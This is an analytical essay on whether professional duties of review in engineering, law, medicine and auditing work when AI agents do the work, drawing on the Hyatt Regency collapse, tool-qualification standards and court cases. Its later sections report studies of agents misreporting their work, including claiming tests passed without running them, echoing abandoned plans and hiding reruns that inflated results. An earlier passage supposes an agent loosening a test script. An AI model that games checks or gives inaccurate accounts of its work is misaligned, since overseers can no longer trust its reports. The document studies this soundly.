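Each state licenses its own engineers, but many state laws draw on a model law from NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards for engineers and surveyors. According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the model law defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision" of engineering work. The society adds that the engineer must be active in the work from conception to completion, and must either make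 the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Someone who reviews drawings that others have prepared, without having helped develop the design, is not in responsible charge. The society's code of ethics also forbids engineers to sign "any plan or document not prepared under their direction and control".

State definitions vary, but they mostly concern how the design is made. *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code requires the engineer to exercise independent control and direction over the investigation or design. The Wisconsin Administrative Code requires active supervision and control of the "preparation" of plans. The Alabama Administrative Code requires legal responsibility as well as control and supervision.

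North Carolina recently changed its rule on engineers' control over their work. The old version listed five things an engineer had to control: research, planning, design, field supervision and review of the work product. According to the state's licensing board, NCBELS (2024), the new version drops the word "employee" and requires the engineer to have full professional knowledge of the work as well as control over it. Ethics training slides from the state's transportation department, NCDOT (2026), repeat the requirement. The rule could now apply to work done by an AI agent, which the old reference to employees fit poorly. However, full professional knowledge of everything an agent did would be a very demanding standard.

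Responsible charge exists partly to stop plan stamping, in which an engineer sells the use of a seal to unlicensed designers. It also has a technical justification. The drawing of a retaining wall gives its thickness and reinforcement, but usually not every assumption behind them. If the designer assumed that the groundwater would stay three metres below the surface, and it sometimes rises to one metre, the wall may be too weak even though every calculation is correct. A reviewer who sees only the drawing has to think to ask about the groundwater, unlike an engineer who chose the assumed water level at the start.

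In principle, this makes responsible charge better suited to agents than a duty to check output. An engineer can decide in advance which assumptions an agent may make, which files it may change and when it must stop. The requirement about decisions is harder to apply, because when an agent tries forty foundation designs and returns one, it is unclear whether the engineer made the decisions in that design, directed the agent that made them, or merely accepted them. The definitions were written with junior engineers in mind, who can explain their choices and be told to make different ones next time.

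### An ethics opinion on AI in design

The society's ethics board applied these rules to AI in Case 24-02, published as NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. For one client, an environmental engineer used AI on a report about a groundwater contaminant and on plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

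The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge over the drafting tool and its output, though it did not object to the tool itself. It compared using AI to giving a problem to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints beforehand, challenge the recommendations, and accept the design only after understanding it.

Anyone who reads the plans closely can see misaligned dimensions. The missing safety features are an omission, so the reliable way to find them is the auditor's method of starting from another source, which here would be the list of features in the regulations. The board called for a "comprehensive verification process" without describing one.

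The board's reasoning about the report is harder to follow. It concluded that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because he or she had reviewed it thoroughly and adjusted the text. But when it discussed the plans, the board quoted the society's position that reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough. Perhaps the report was different because the engineer was involved from the beginning, having observed the site for more than a year, gathered the information and written the prompts. If that is enough, responsible charge requires less than it appears to, because the user of almost any AI agent could supply the inputs, write a few prompts and check the result.

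The board also criticised the engineer for entering the client's information into what the opinion calls an "open-source interface" without permission. It treated this as equivalent to making the information public, which is too sweeping, since a firm can run open-source software on its own computers without sending anything to anyone. But the board was right to consider conduct that did not appear in either document.

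Earlier opinions show how the board came to regard software as a tool. In Case 90-6, about 35 years ago, it allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting systems, whether they had prepared the documents themselves or directed others who did. Case 98-3 involved a CD-ROM advertised with the words "never designed a highway before? No problem." An engineer bought it and began offering design services without relevant experience, which the board found unethical. Both decisions depended on whether the engineer's own judgment still governed the design.

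### Recent statements from boards and societies

Licensing boards have mostly kept to that approach. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors told its licensees in a policy advisory that AI software is a tool and that the state's practice laws do not directly ban it. At the national level, NCEES's *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025) records workshops on AI for engineers and surveyors at the council's August 2025 meeting. A year later, the committee that maintains the model law and rules proposed 13 changes, listed in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). The changes cover matters such as references for applicants and exam fees for people with military orders, and none concerns AI or responsible charge.

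Engineering firms have taken a broader view. *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), published in August by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of a trade association for engineering companies, covers the risks AI creates for firms as organisations and how firms can govern them. A summary in the trade publication HPAC Engineering, *ACEC Research* (2026), emphasises that engineers remain responsible for the quality of their work whether or not they use AI. It also recommends that legal, personnel and executive departments coordinate, which is sensible because a structural engineer rarely decides which company systems an AI agent can write to.

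NSPE goes further in an undated position statement on AI. It would hold people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety to the same standards as licensed engineers. That would extend responsibility to people the user never meets. The standards would be hard to apply to developers of a general-purpose model, who may not know that someone is using it to design a bridge.

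### The Hyatt Regency walkways

The best-known American case about an engineer's duty to review work by others long predates AI. On 17 July 1981 two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people, according to the Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). (Federal investigators had counted 113 in their report the following February.)

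One walkway was on the fourth floor and the other directly below it on the second. In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and ran down through both. Each walkway rested on nuts screwed onto the rods beneath its beams, so the rods supported the two walkways separately. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this arrangement difficult to make and proposed two sets of shorter rods. The upper set would hold the fourth-floor walkway, and the lower set would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one.

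Let *P* be the load that one walkway places on the connection at a single rod. With a continuous rod, the nut under the second-floor beam supports *P*, and the rod carries that force to the roof without loading the fourth-floor beam. The nut under the fourth-floor beam supports only the fourth-floor walkway's load, also *P*. With two rods, the lower rod pulls down on the fourth-floor beam with a force of *P*. The nut under that beam must then support both walkways' loads, 2*P*.

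| Part of the structure | One continuous rod | Two shorter rods |
|---|---|---|
| Second-floor connection | *P* | *P* |
| Rod between the floors | *P* | *P* |
| Fourth-floor connection | *P* | 2*P* |
| Rod from fourth floor to roof | 2*P* | 2*P* |

It is like the difference between two people holding the same rope and one person holding the rope while the other hangs from their ankles. The rope carries the same weight in both cases, but in the second the upper person's grip must support both people.

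In *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), the federal investigators Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues put *P* at about 20,300 pounds, including the weight of the crowd that the building code required designers to allow for. The change raised the design load on each fourth-floor connection to 40,700 pounds. With a normal safety margin, a connection designed for that load should have withstood at least 68,000 pounds before failing. The actual connections could withstand about 18,600 pounds on average, which was 27% of that minimum and barely enough to hold up the empty walkways.

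Even without the doubling, the original design was inadequate. Its connections would have had about 60% of the strength that the code implied, but Marshall and colleagues concluded that they would have supported the people who were there that evening.

The change was visible in the fabricator's shop drawings, the detailed drawings for making the steel parts, which went to the structural engineers for approval. One of their technicians compared the sizes and materials of the parts with the design, noticed that one rod had become two, and raised it with Daniel Duncan, the engineer in charge of the project's structural work. Duncan replied that the arrangement was "basically the same as the one rod concept". As the table shows, that was true of everything except the connection. Duncan never put the connection's components together, on paper or mentally, to see how it would work, and the Missouri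 Court of Appeals found it reasonable to infer that he had not done the necessary calculations.

Duncan and Havens had also misunderstood each other about who was designing the connection. Duncan said he had meant the fabricator to design it, but his drawings looked as if he had already designed it himself, and Havens relied on them. A similar misunderstanding could arise between two AI agents if each treats the other's output as finished work.

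### What the court said about delegation

Missouri's licensing board revoked the certificates of Duncan, his superior Jack Gillum and their firm, G.C.E. In 1988 the appeals court upheld the revocations, although it reversed one finding of misconduct against Gillum because the board had not charged him with it.

The engineers argued that structural engineers customarily let fabricators design some steel connections. The court accepted that engineers could give this work to a fabricator, but held that the engineer remained responsible for its adequacy. It wrote, "Custom, practice, or 'bottom line' necessity cannot alter that responsibility". This is stricter than the ordinary standard of care because Missouri had a statute on the subject. A commentary in STRUCTURE magazine notes that custom may have shifted practical but not legal responsibility for the connection.

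Gillum made a better argument when he testified that he could not accept responsibility for the work of people he had no authority to direct. He had sealed the structural drawings, but Havens's staff later prepared the shop drawings. His argument is close to the reasoning behind responsible charge, in which responsibility comes with control. The court rejected the argument because, under Missouri law at the time, an engineer who sealed any plan became responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a signed statement disclaiming specific documents, and Gillum had not attached one. The court described his duty as "non-delegable".

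The court held that the engineers breached their duty no later than when their design was incorporated into the building with their approval, whether or not it ever collapsed. It also noted in a footnote that the faults in the original drawings might not have been critical if someone had meaningfully reviewed the shop drawings.

The firm's procedures counted against it because they called for a detailed check of connections like this one. STRUCTURE magazine concludes that a policy a firm does not follow may be worse than no policy. This should worry firms that promise a full human review of everything their AI tools produce.

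The Hyatt case is good evidence for careful review but weaker evidence that review cannot work, because the engineers had received documents showing the decisive change. The case is relevant to agents because the change was not in the drawings Gillum had sealed. Suppose an agent with access to an engineer's email answers a fabricator's question and approves a substitution. The substitution could make the building unsafe even if the sealed drawings were perfect. A statute like Missouri's would probably make the engineer responsible for the agent's answer, even if they never saw it. This would give the engineer a strong reason to find out what the agent had sent, but would not make it any easier to do so.

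### Qualifying a tool in advance

Responsible charge is less useful when the work is a calculation that nobody could do by hand in a reasonable time. In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, cracked and sank in a fjord during a ballast test. Its designers had used a finite element program, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the stresses in each. They divided a critical part of the structure too crudely, so the analysis underestimated the shear stresses there by about 47% and the walls were built too weak. Nobody made an adequate independent check. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million. A more careful analysis afterwards predicted that the base would fail at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual depth of 65 metres.

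The program gave a poor answer because of how engineers had set up the problem, not because it had malfunctioned. They therefore needed evidence that it worked for this use, not just that it worked in general.

DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, takes this into account. It normally requires developers to carry out many checks, such as reviewing the code and testing it against its requirements. If a tool eliminates, reduces or automates one of these processes, and nobody verifies the tool's output as the standard prescribes, the developers must qualify the tool by showing that it gives at least as much confidence as the process it replaces.

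Suppose a tool turns a diagram of an aircraft's flight controls into computer code. Engineers have to qualify the tool only if they trust it enough to skip some of the reviews and tests they would do on code written by a person. How much evidence they need to qualify it depends on what the tool could do wrong and how serious a software failure would be. For software whose failure could cause a crash, a tool that writes code has to meet the highest of five qualification levels, which involves work comparable to developing the flight software itself. A tool that can only fail to notice an error usually has to meet the lowest level, or a higher one if engineers also use its results to justify skipping some other check.

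DO-178C's approach is a more disciplined version of the American Bar Association's advice that lawyers can check less when they have good experience with a tool. Developers have to specify what the tool is supposed to do, test it in the relevant conditions and record which version they tested, because a general impression of reliability does not count.

Under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, a company starts by assessing whether an error in a tool could introduce a safety-related fault or prevent someone from detecting one. If it could, the company also assesses how likely its process is to prevent or catch the error.

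| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the process would prevent or catch it | Tool confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | 1 |
| Yes | High | 1 |
| Yes | Medium | 2 |
| Yes | Low | 3 |

A tool at level 1 needs no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, engineers can qualify a tool by methods such as testing it or assessing how its maker developed it. The choice of method depends on the level and on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle's system would be. The name is confusing because a higher level means the company needs more confidence in the tool, not that it has more.

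The rating applies to a tool as used in a particular process, so the same tool can be at level 1 in one company and level 3 in another. It could also differ between two tasks done by one AI agent. Suppose an agent writes braking software and can edit the scripts that test it. Engineers review the braking code line by line, so they are likely to catch an error there. But if nobody reviews the scripts, the agent could loosen a test and the faulty code would pass. The overall rating ought to reflect the risk from the scripts, so someone first has to know that the agent can change them.

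### Could an AI model be qualified?

Developers can use an AI model under either standard without qualifying it if they check its output fully. This saves them time on writing but not on checking. Qualification matters when they want to check less.

A model with a narrow task, such as comparing the dimensions on a drawing with those in a parts list, is a plausible candidate for qualification. A company could specify the right answers, test the model on thousands of drawings and keep using the same version. Variation between runs would be a complication, since the 1992 edition of the aviation standard, DO-178B, allowed only deterministic tools to be qualified, meaning tools that give the same output for the same input. A harder problem is that even a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, or a different answer when someone changes a label that should not matter.

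General-purpose agents are much harder to qualify because nobody can write down the correct result for every task they might receive. They also change often. The evidence for one version does not automatically apply to the next, so engineers have to assess each change and repeat the affected tests. In conventional software they can often trace a change to particular functions, but retraining a language model may alter its behaviour on almost any task. Engineers have no comparable way to show that most of the old evidence still holds. If the provider updates a hosted model without notice, a company may not know that it needs to test again.

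A company can avoid some of this by running a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. But it then misses improvements, including corrections to known faults, and aircraft programmes last for decades. It also has to keep the prompts, the connected tools and the software around the model unchanged, because a change to any of these can alter what the agent does.

Aviation regulators have mostly begun with fixed models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's second concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers models that developers freeze before approval, not ones that continue learning in service. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also distinguishes "learned" systems from "learning" ones. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have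 been working together on a process standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning. For cars, ISO published a specification on AI safety, ISO/PAS 8800, at the end of 2024. Most of this work concerns AI that runs inside an aircraft or car. Only part of it applies to an AI agent that an engineer uses to design the vehicle, and a model frozen for approval is quite different from a service that its provider updates every few months.

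A more promising approach is to qualify a checker instead of the AI model. DO-330, the companion standard on tools, discusses using a qualified tool to verify the output of an unqualified one. The model could then change freely, so long as a stable, conventional program tested everything it produced. This works well for properties that engineers can state exactly, such as whether a calculation can ever divide by zero, but not for properties that nobody thought to include. A program that checked only the Hyatt's rods would have found the same forces in them before and after the change and missed the problem at the connection.

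## Do the duties assume that the reviewer sees everything?

Someone who reviews only an agent's deliverable has the same limitation as a program that checks only the Hyatt's rods. Whether this is a defect in the professional duties depends on what the duties ask for. The argument that it is a defect has four premises:

1. The professional's duty is to verify the agent's output.
2. Verifying something requires access to it.
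3. An agent's output includes every surface where it affects the client, the patient or the public.
4. The professional normally sees only some of those surfaces.

If all four premises are true, either the professional cannot meet the duty or the duty covers only part of the output. The easiest way to avoid the first outcome is to drop the third premise and count only the deliverable as output, but then the duty covers only part of what the AI produced.

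The duties "assume" full visibility in the sense that they protect people as intended only if the reviewer can see all of the work. This is not a claim about what their drafters believed, since most of them probably never considered the question.

### Reasonable confidence and indirect evidence

Few rules demand verification without qualification. The American Bar Association's ethics committee asks lawyers for an appropriate degree of verification, California's SB 574 calls for reasonable steps, and auditing standards call for sufficient appropriate evidence. A lawyer could therefore reject the first premise by arguing that she owes her client reasonable confidence in the work as a whole, and that reading the most important document gives her that confidence.

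Whether checking the brief is enough depends on the risk in everything else the agent left. In the constructed case, the agent left a brief and eight other lasting effects. Suppose each of the eight has a 3% chance of containing a serious error, independently of the others and of the brief. The brief is longer and harder, so suppose its chance is 30%. Before any review, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − 0.70 × 0.97⁸, or about 45%. A perfect check of the brief lowers this to 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%.

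That is a large improvement, and for low-stakes work it may be reasonable to stop there. But rereading the brief can't reduce the risk below 22%. The percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would leave some risk that rereading can't remove, and that risk grows with the number of things the agent does outside the brief. A standard of reasonableness weakens the first premise, but it doesn't help a lawyer who has no grounds for confidence in the other eight items.

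A good objection to the second premise is that the reviewer's grounds for confidence need not come from inspection. If the firm has not given the agent access to email, she can be confident that it sent none without opening any folders. Similarly, auditors test a company's controls when they can't test every transaction, and aircraft developers qualify software tools when they don't plan to verify all of the tools' output.

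English tribunals accept something similar when parties use software to find the documents they must exchange before a trial. Nobody reads every document that the software sets aside. *The evolving standard* (Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, 2026) reports that in *Gormsen v Meta* (2025) the Competition Appeal Tribunal let the supervising solicitor decide how to search for documents. The tribunal did not accept that using AI for this is automatically an experiment, at least when people also review documents, control the quality and sign off the result.

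The second premise is therefore false as stated, but it is true that verifying something requires access either to the thing itself or to evidence that bears on it. This weaker requirement is still demanding. The evidence has to concern the right surface, because a hundred sound briefs give a professional little reason to trust an agent's emails. The professional also has to know that the surface exists, because someone who doesn't know about an agent's memory folder won't test the controls on it.

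### Does "output" mean the finished product?

In ordinary English, the output of a process is what comes out at the end. Many people would call the brief the output and the calendar entry a side effect, and on that reading the third premise is false.

Which reading is better depends on the rule's purpose. Rule 11 exists to protect courts from baseless papers, so it is not a defect that it doesn't cover a law firm's calendar. A general duty of competence exists to protect the client, who is harmed just as much if a privileged memo reaches the other side with an email as with the brief. The third premise is therefore hard to reject for duties of this kind.

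Other duties don't always make up for a rule's narrow coverage. Those that apply to the misdirected email mostly require precautions. The practical danger is that a professional who has verified the one item a rule names will think the checking is finished.

Stephens (2026), in *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, presents the ambiguity as a dilemma. Joe Stephens works for Steno, a legal technology company, so he has a commercial interest in how freely lawyers can use such tools. His column, published on 2 July, quotes the duty to verify "any output" from the March draft of California's amendments, although the State Bar of California's ethics committee had approved the revised draft on 12 June. The dilemma still applies to any rule that requires lawyers to verify AI output, including SB 574.

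Suppose a lawyer asks an agent to find the gaps in an opponent's brief, research the counterarguments and draft a response. Stephens argues that "output", read literally, means the finished response, and that checking only this may miss errors in the intermediate steps, which the lawyer never sees. The literal reading may therefore protect clients too little. A stricter reading would require the lawyer to retrace every step, which amounts to doing the work by hand and removes the reason for using the agent.

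The dilemma arises only if "output" has just two readings. In the constructed case, the literal reading covers only the brief, and the strict reading covers all 214 tool calls. But a third reading could cover the nine lasting effects, one of which is the brief. At two minutes each, the lawyer could check the other eight in sixteen minutes, compared with 107 minutes to read the log. She would find both errors if she opened the attachment, but she would be too late to stop the email unless the agent had to wait for her.

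This intermediate reading only partly answers Stephens's worry. An adverse case that the agent left out would not appear in any of the nine lasting effects, so the lawyer would have to do some research of her own or look through the agent's searches. That is still far less work than retracing every step, but the need for it would not follow from any definition of "output".

Stephens foresees, as one possible outcome, an exception for agents under which thorough verification of the final product would be enough. That exception would remove the ambiguity by adopting the reading that Stephens thinks may require too little. Stephens also treats the absence of the words "agentic AI" from the draft as significant. But the California Supreme Court (2025) had only directed the State Bar to *consider* adding guidance on agents. The State Bar of California did add some to its updated practical guidance,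 which is not binding.

### Records that nobody opens

The fourth premise may not hold with better software. If the professional can open a complete log, the agent's other work is hidden only in the sense that they don't usually look at it.

The English case *Re an Office-Holder; Cork v Smith* (2026) shows why that isn't quite enough. An insolvency practitioner was changing firms, and solicitors at Pinsent Masons applied for a routine order transferring his cases. The judge asked what power the court had to release him from liability as a liquidator. As Judge Mullen recounts, a junior solicitor put the question to the firm's AI tool, which invented the text of a rule. The firm then quoted that text in a letter to the court.

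Although the tool was used as a chatbot, not an agent, its transcripts ran to 59 pages. They contained several warnings to check the wording against the official text, which the junior does not appear to have done. The responsible partner told the junior that the letter looked "good to go", and a senior associate approved it an hour later. Neither knew that AI had been involved. Both had already given their approval when the last warning came at 2.42 that afternoon. The letter went out nine minutes later.

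The record existed, and the firm could produce it once the judge demanded an explanation, but it had not been part of the review. The fourth premise is about what professionals *normally* see, and it will stay true as long as firms open the log only after a disaster. If they opened it routinely, and if the logs were accurate and short enough to be useful, the premise would become false and the argument would fail. That is a good reason to change the routine, but it doesn't show that the duties already work without the change.

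Courts may also come to expect reviewers to open a record when they have cause to and can do so in two minutes, as a reasonable professional arguably should. Changes in the software will then change which omissions count as things the reviewer could not see and which count as things the reviewer did not bother to look at.

With these corrections, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. The duties assume that the reviewer has some evidence about every surface that matters, but not that the reviewer inspects everything. Most of the duties leave the reviewer to find out which surfaces matter.

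### Responsibility regardless of what the professional saw

A simpler view is that a verification duty is mainly a way of assigning responsibility. On this view, a lawyer's signature means that the lawyer will answer for the work, not that they have seen everything. The whole argument would then miss the point, because what the professional saw is no more relevant than whether a restaurant owner watched the chef cook a particular fish.

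The view has advantages. Clients rarely know what their lawyer looked at, and shouldn't have to prove it. A professional who answers for everything has no reason to avoid looking and a strong reason to choose tools carefully. The view also matches what many judges and professional bodies say. Menzies (2026), in *AI in practice*, tells members of ICAS, a Scotland-based body for chartered accountants, that supervisors remain responsible for work they delegate whether or not AI is involved.

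The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, further supports this, though it does not bind courts. The taskforce defines AI by its autonomy. Whittaker, who served in the expert group, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (2026) that this autonomy includes opaque reasoning and users' limited ability to control the output. The taskforce therefore had in mind systems that users cannot fully see into, and it still concluded that people and companies must bear the liability.

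The UKJT's legal statement also considered AI that acts without instructions for each step. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for the resulting harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. An email to the wrong person is clearly foreseeable. Academic opinion has been less settled. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, observes that scholars often say developers and deployers should not be liable in tort.

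The view is strongest for institutions with duties they cannot delegate, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely, because their liability does not depend on what anyone saw. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that such an institution is likely to be liable for harm it had a duty to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

For an individual lawyer, doctor or accountant, the statement supports a weaker conclusion. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes fault as the dominant basis of professional liability and lists failures that could amount to it, including inadequate testing, ignorance of a tool's limits and poor human oversight. A professional who has avoided all of these has a defence, and when nobody is at fault the client or patient may have to bear the loss. To decide whether a professional's oversight was adequate, a court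 has to ask how much of the AI's work they could have seen.

Responsibility may also shift from users to developers as agents become more capable. Pinsent Masons, the firm in the insolvency case, reads the taskforce as saying that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developers are to be liable.

### What the two judgments decided

*Elden* began with an appeal against a tax bill. HMRC, the UK tax authority, asked the tribunal to strike out the appeal because Gary Elden and his advisers, a firm of chartered accountants, had repeatedly missed deadlines. The firm's written reply summarised five earlier cases. Allatt (2026), in *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC*, read several in full and found that some summaries had little to do with the decisions. One summary described a case as a warning against striking out appeals lightly, but the case was about penalties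 for filing payroll returns late.

The accountants at first neither confirmed nor denied using AI, and said that it didn't matter. Allatt partly agreed. Whether they had used AI was to some extent beside the point, because the human who relies on it "bears the responsibility for the accuracy". The judge found that the summaries came from AI and that the lack of checking amounted to professional incompetence. (The appeal itself survived.)

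In the insolvency case, Judge Mullen accepted that the two supervisors had not known about the AI tool and had not meant to mislead anyone. They were still accountable for the junior's work, and he publicly admonished them. He made no final findings of fact and left any discipline to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself.

Both judgments are often cited for the principle that professionals answer for AI work regardless, but their facts support it less than their language does. In both cases the error was in a document the responsible people had, and they could have found it by looking up a rule or reading a decision of about ten pages. Mullen gave this as a reason for criticising the supervisors. Neither judge had to decide what a professional owes when the error is somewhere they did not look and had no particular reason to look.

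Pinsent Masons' second letter comes closer. After the judge pointed out that the quoted wording was not in the insolvency rules, the junior used the AI tool again to draft an explanation, which described the invented text as a summary of several real provisions. The senior associate checked that the letter cited those provisions accurately. But its account of where the text had come from was false, and the evidence of that was in transcripts she had not seen. Mullen held that she should have established with the junior how the first letter came about, which is a duty to look behind the document. But he also thought the explanation was untenable on its own terms, so a sceptical reader could have rejected it without the transcripts.

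Perrault (2026), a tax disputes lawyer commenting on the case in the Law Gazette, expects harder cases, such as one where an AI summary leaves out a qualification that changes the conclusion but is otherwise accurate and well written. Perrault suggests that the real question will sometimes be whether appropriate supervision would have identified the mistake. If courts adopt that test, professionals will be responsible only for mistakes they would have found by supervising properly, so their responsibility will depend on what proper supervision of an agent includes.

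### Can responsibility without access guide conduct?

A rule can settle who pays after something goes wrong, and it can guide what people do beforehand. A rule that holds reviewers responsible for AI work they can't access still serves the first purpose well, because insurers can price the risk and clients know whom to sue.

A rule that makes professionals responsible for all of an agent's work can influence how they use the agent. A sole practitioner who knows that she will answer for every email her agent sends may take away its access to email, require it to ask first, or decide not to use it. These are sensible responses, and none of them requires her to see everything. But the rule doesn't help her decide how to review the work, such as whether to open the calendar or the shared folder first.

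It gives even less guidance to someone who did not choose the agent's permissions. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. Elish argued in a 2019 article that while a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human in a moral crumple zone takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

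One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. They were competent and were looking at the right panel, so making them more responsible would not have shown them that the valve was open.

In the insolvency case, by contrast, the supervisors had full control over the letter, and a few minutes on a government website would have saved them. A lawyer who switches off her agent's approval requests to save time could also have easily avoided the problem. An employed doctor lacks this control if the hospital installed the agent, chose its permissions and restricted the logs to the IT department. If the agent sends a patient the wrong instructions, holding the doctor responsible would not prevent the next mistake,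 because the doctor could have done nothing differently short of refusing to use the hospital's system. Tschider makes the related point in the Yale Journal of Law & Technology that a human in the loop cannot overcome poor design.

A fair test would be whether the person could have prevented the harm with the knowledge and authority they had at the time. If not, responsibility belongs with whoever set the permissions. The taskforce already takes this approach to hospitals, but professional boards mostly don't take it in disciplinary cases, because they license individuals.

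Whether a reviewer looks also matters because the law often attaches consequences to looking. Under the American rules for lawyers, a false statement to an outsider is a violation only if the lawyer knows it is false. Mishcon de Reya reports that the taskforce thinks someone who manually reviews AI output before publication is more likely to count as its publisher under English defamation law. A cynical adviser could conclude that not opening the log is safer. Duties to supervise are supposed to prevent this, but they do so only if not knowing what an agent did can itself be a breach.

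Even careful advice tends to assume that the AI produces a single visible answer. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians record why they used a tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is good advice for using a chatbot. But a doctor whose agent made two hundred calls could record the first prompt and her agreement with the final note, and the record would still omit most of what the agent did.

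In *Elden*, the judge, Allatt, ordered that the next written argument come with the full text of every case it cited and direct quotations with paragraph numbers. Anyone other than Elden who contributed would have to state which facts, summaries or references they had personally checked. This was more useful than restating who was responsible, because contributors would know what they had to do before signing, and anything nobody had checked would be missing from everyone's statement.

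### The four professions compared

Each profession addresses a different part of the problem. Auditors know how to look for what is missing, and engineers have to control the work while it is under way, but neither profession's rules were written for an assistant that contacts third parties while it works. The table greatly simplifies the rules, which vary between states and countries.

| Profession | What the professional checks | Tests for omissions | Control of the process | Reliance without inspection |
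|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Court papers and citations, and other AI output under some rules | In places, such as missing controlling authority | Reasonable supervision | Less checking for familiar tools and modest tasks, but not for citations in court papers |
| Medicine | Notes and other records, and sometimes the basis of a recommendation | Records must be complete, but the rules prescribe no test | Little, beyond the general standard of care | Authorised autonomous tests, and in California labelled messages to patients |
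| Accounting (audit) | Evidence behind the accounts | Yes, as a separate objective | Direction, supervision and review of the team | After testing controls, or for some tools after strong results in testing |
| Engineering | Designs and the decisions behind them | Mainly by comparison with codes and requirements | Yes, through responsible charge | For aircraft and car software, after tool qualification or where other checks would catch an error |

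## Whether agents' logs and reports show what they did

Professionals who can't inspect everything an agent did need other evidence, most of which comes from three records. The harness writes the action log, which lists the agent's tool calls as they happen. The model writes the agent report, which is usually the last message the user sees, and the reasoning text, which many models produce before they act.

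In the constructed case, the agent attaches a privileged memo to a scheduling email. A good log would record the time, the recipients and the name of the attached file, but not whether the file was privileged. The agent might report, "I confirmed the hearing date with opposing counsel", which is true but omits the attachment. In its reasoning text, the agent might remark that the memo would give useful background, or it might not mention the memo at all.

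Different parties control these records. The vendor decides what the harness can record, and the firm decides how much of that to collect and keep. A user can ask for a particular kind of report, but the model still writes it. The model's provider decides how much of the reasoning text others can see, and often shows only a summary.

### How much a report leaves out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with logs in a collection of 5,851 coding sessions by real developers, mostly in Claude Code. They defined omission as the share of logged actions that the report doesn't mention. It averaged 0.906, so on average about one action in eleven was mentioned. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

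An ideal report would do badly by this measure. In the constructed case, a report that listed only the nine lasting effects would refer to nine of the 214 calls and score 0.96 for omission. A report that listed twenty searches and none of the emails would do better, at 0.91, which is about the average. Most of what the real reports left out was probably unimportant, since only 0.3% of the logged actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a whole folder. The researchers give no separate figure for how many of those actions the reports mentioned, which a professional would most want to know.

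Some reports also described work that the agent had not done. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files and had not run any tests. In another session, the agent reported creating a request to merge some code when it had only inspected the results of an automated build.

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36. They drew the sample from claims that simple text matching could not settle, so unsupported claims are probably much less common overall. A language model given the same 99 claims accepted 37 of the 63 that the researchers judged unsupported. A firm that has an AI model compare reports with logs could therefore get false reassurance, although this model was small and a stronger one might do better.

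Software that turns a long log into a readable summary may first produce an intermediate report, and the summary can match that report perfectly while repeating all of its mistakes. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) tests summaries against both the intermediate report and the original log, and relies on people to compare them directly with the log.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps in their stated plans. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because it sorts everything into six types of action. But if the pattern holds in other professions, a lawyer who had approved the plan would find such a report reassuring even though the agent had departed from the plan.

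*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting and correcting false reports, defines an agent's report as unfaithful if it states or strongly implies that the agent completed the task as required, but the record of the agent's actions does not support that conclusion. The definition applies whether or not there was any intent to deceive. It is useful but narrow. The agent in the constructed case did finish the brief, so its report would not count as unfaithful even if it never mentioned the emails.

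### Overstated results and undisclosed shortcuts

A report can also mislead by leaving out how the agent got its result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a method for training AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the gain of a recent human method, adjusted for training time, and Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reported inflated results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances of a lucky score. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol did not mention them.

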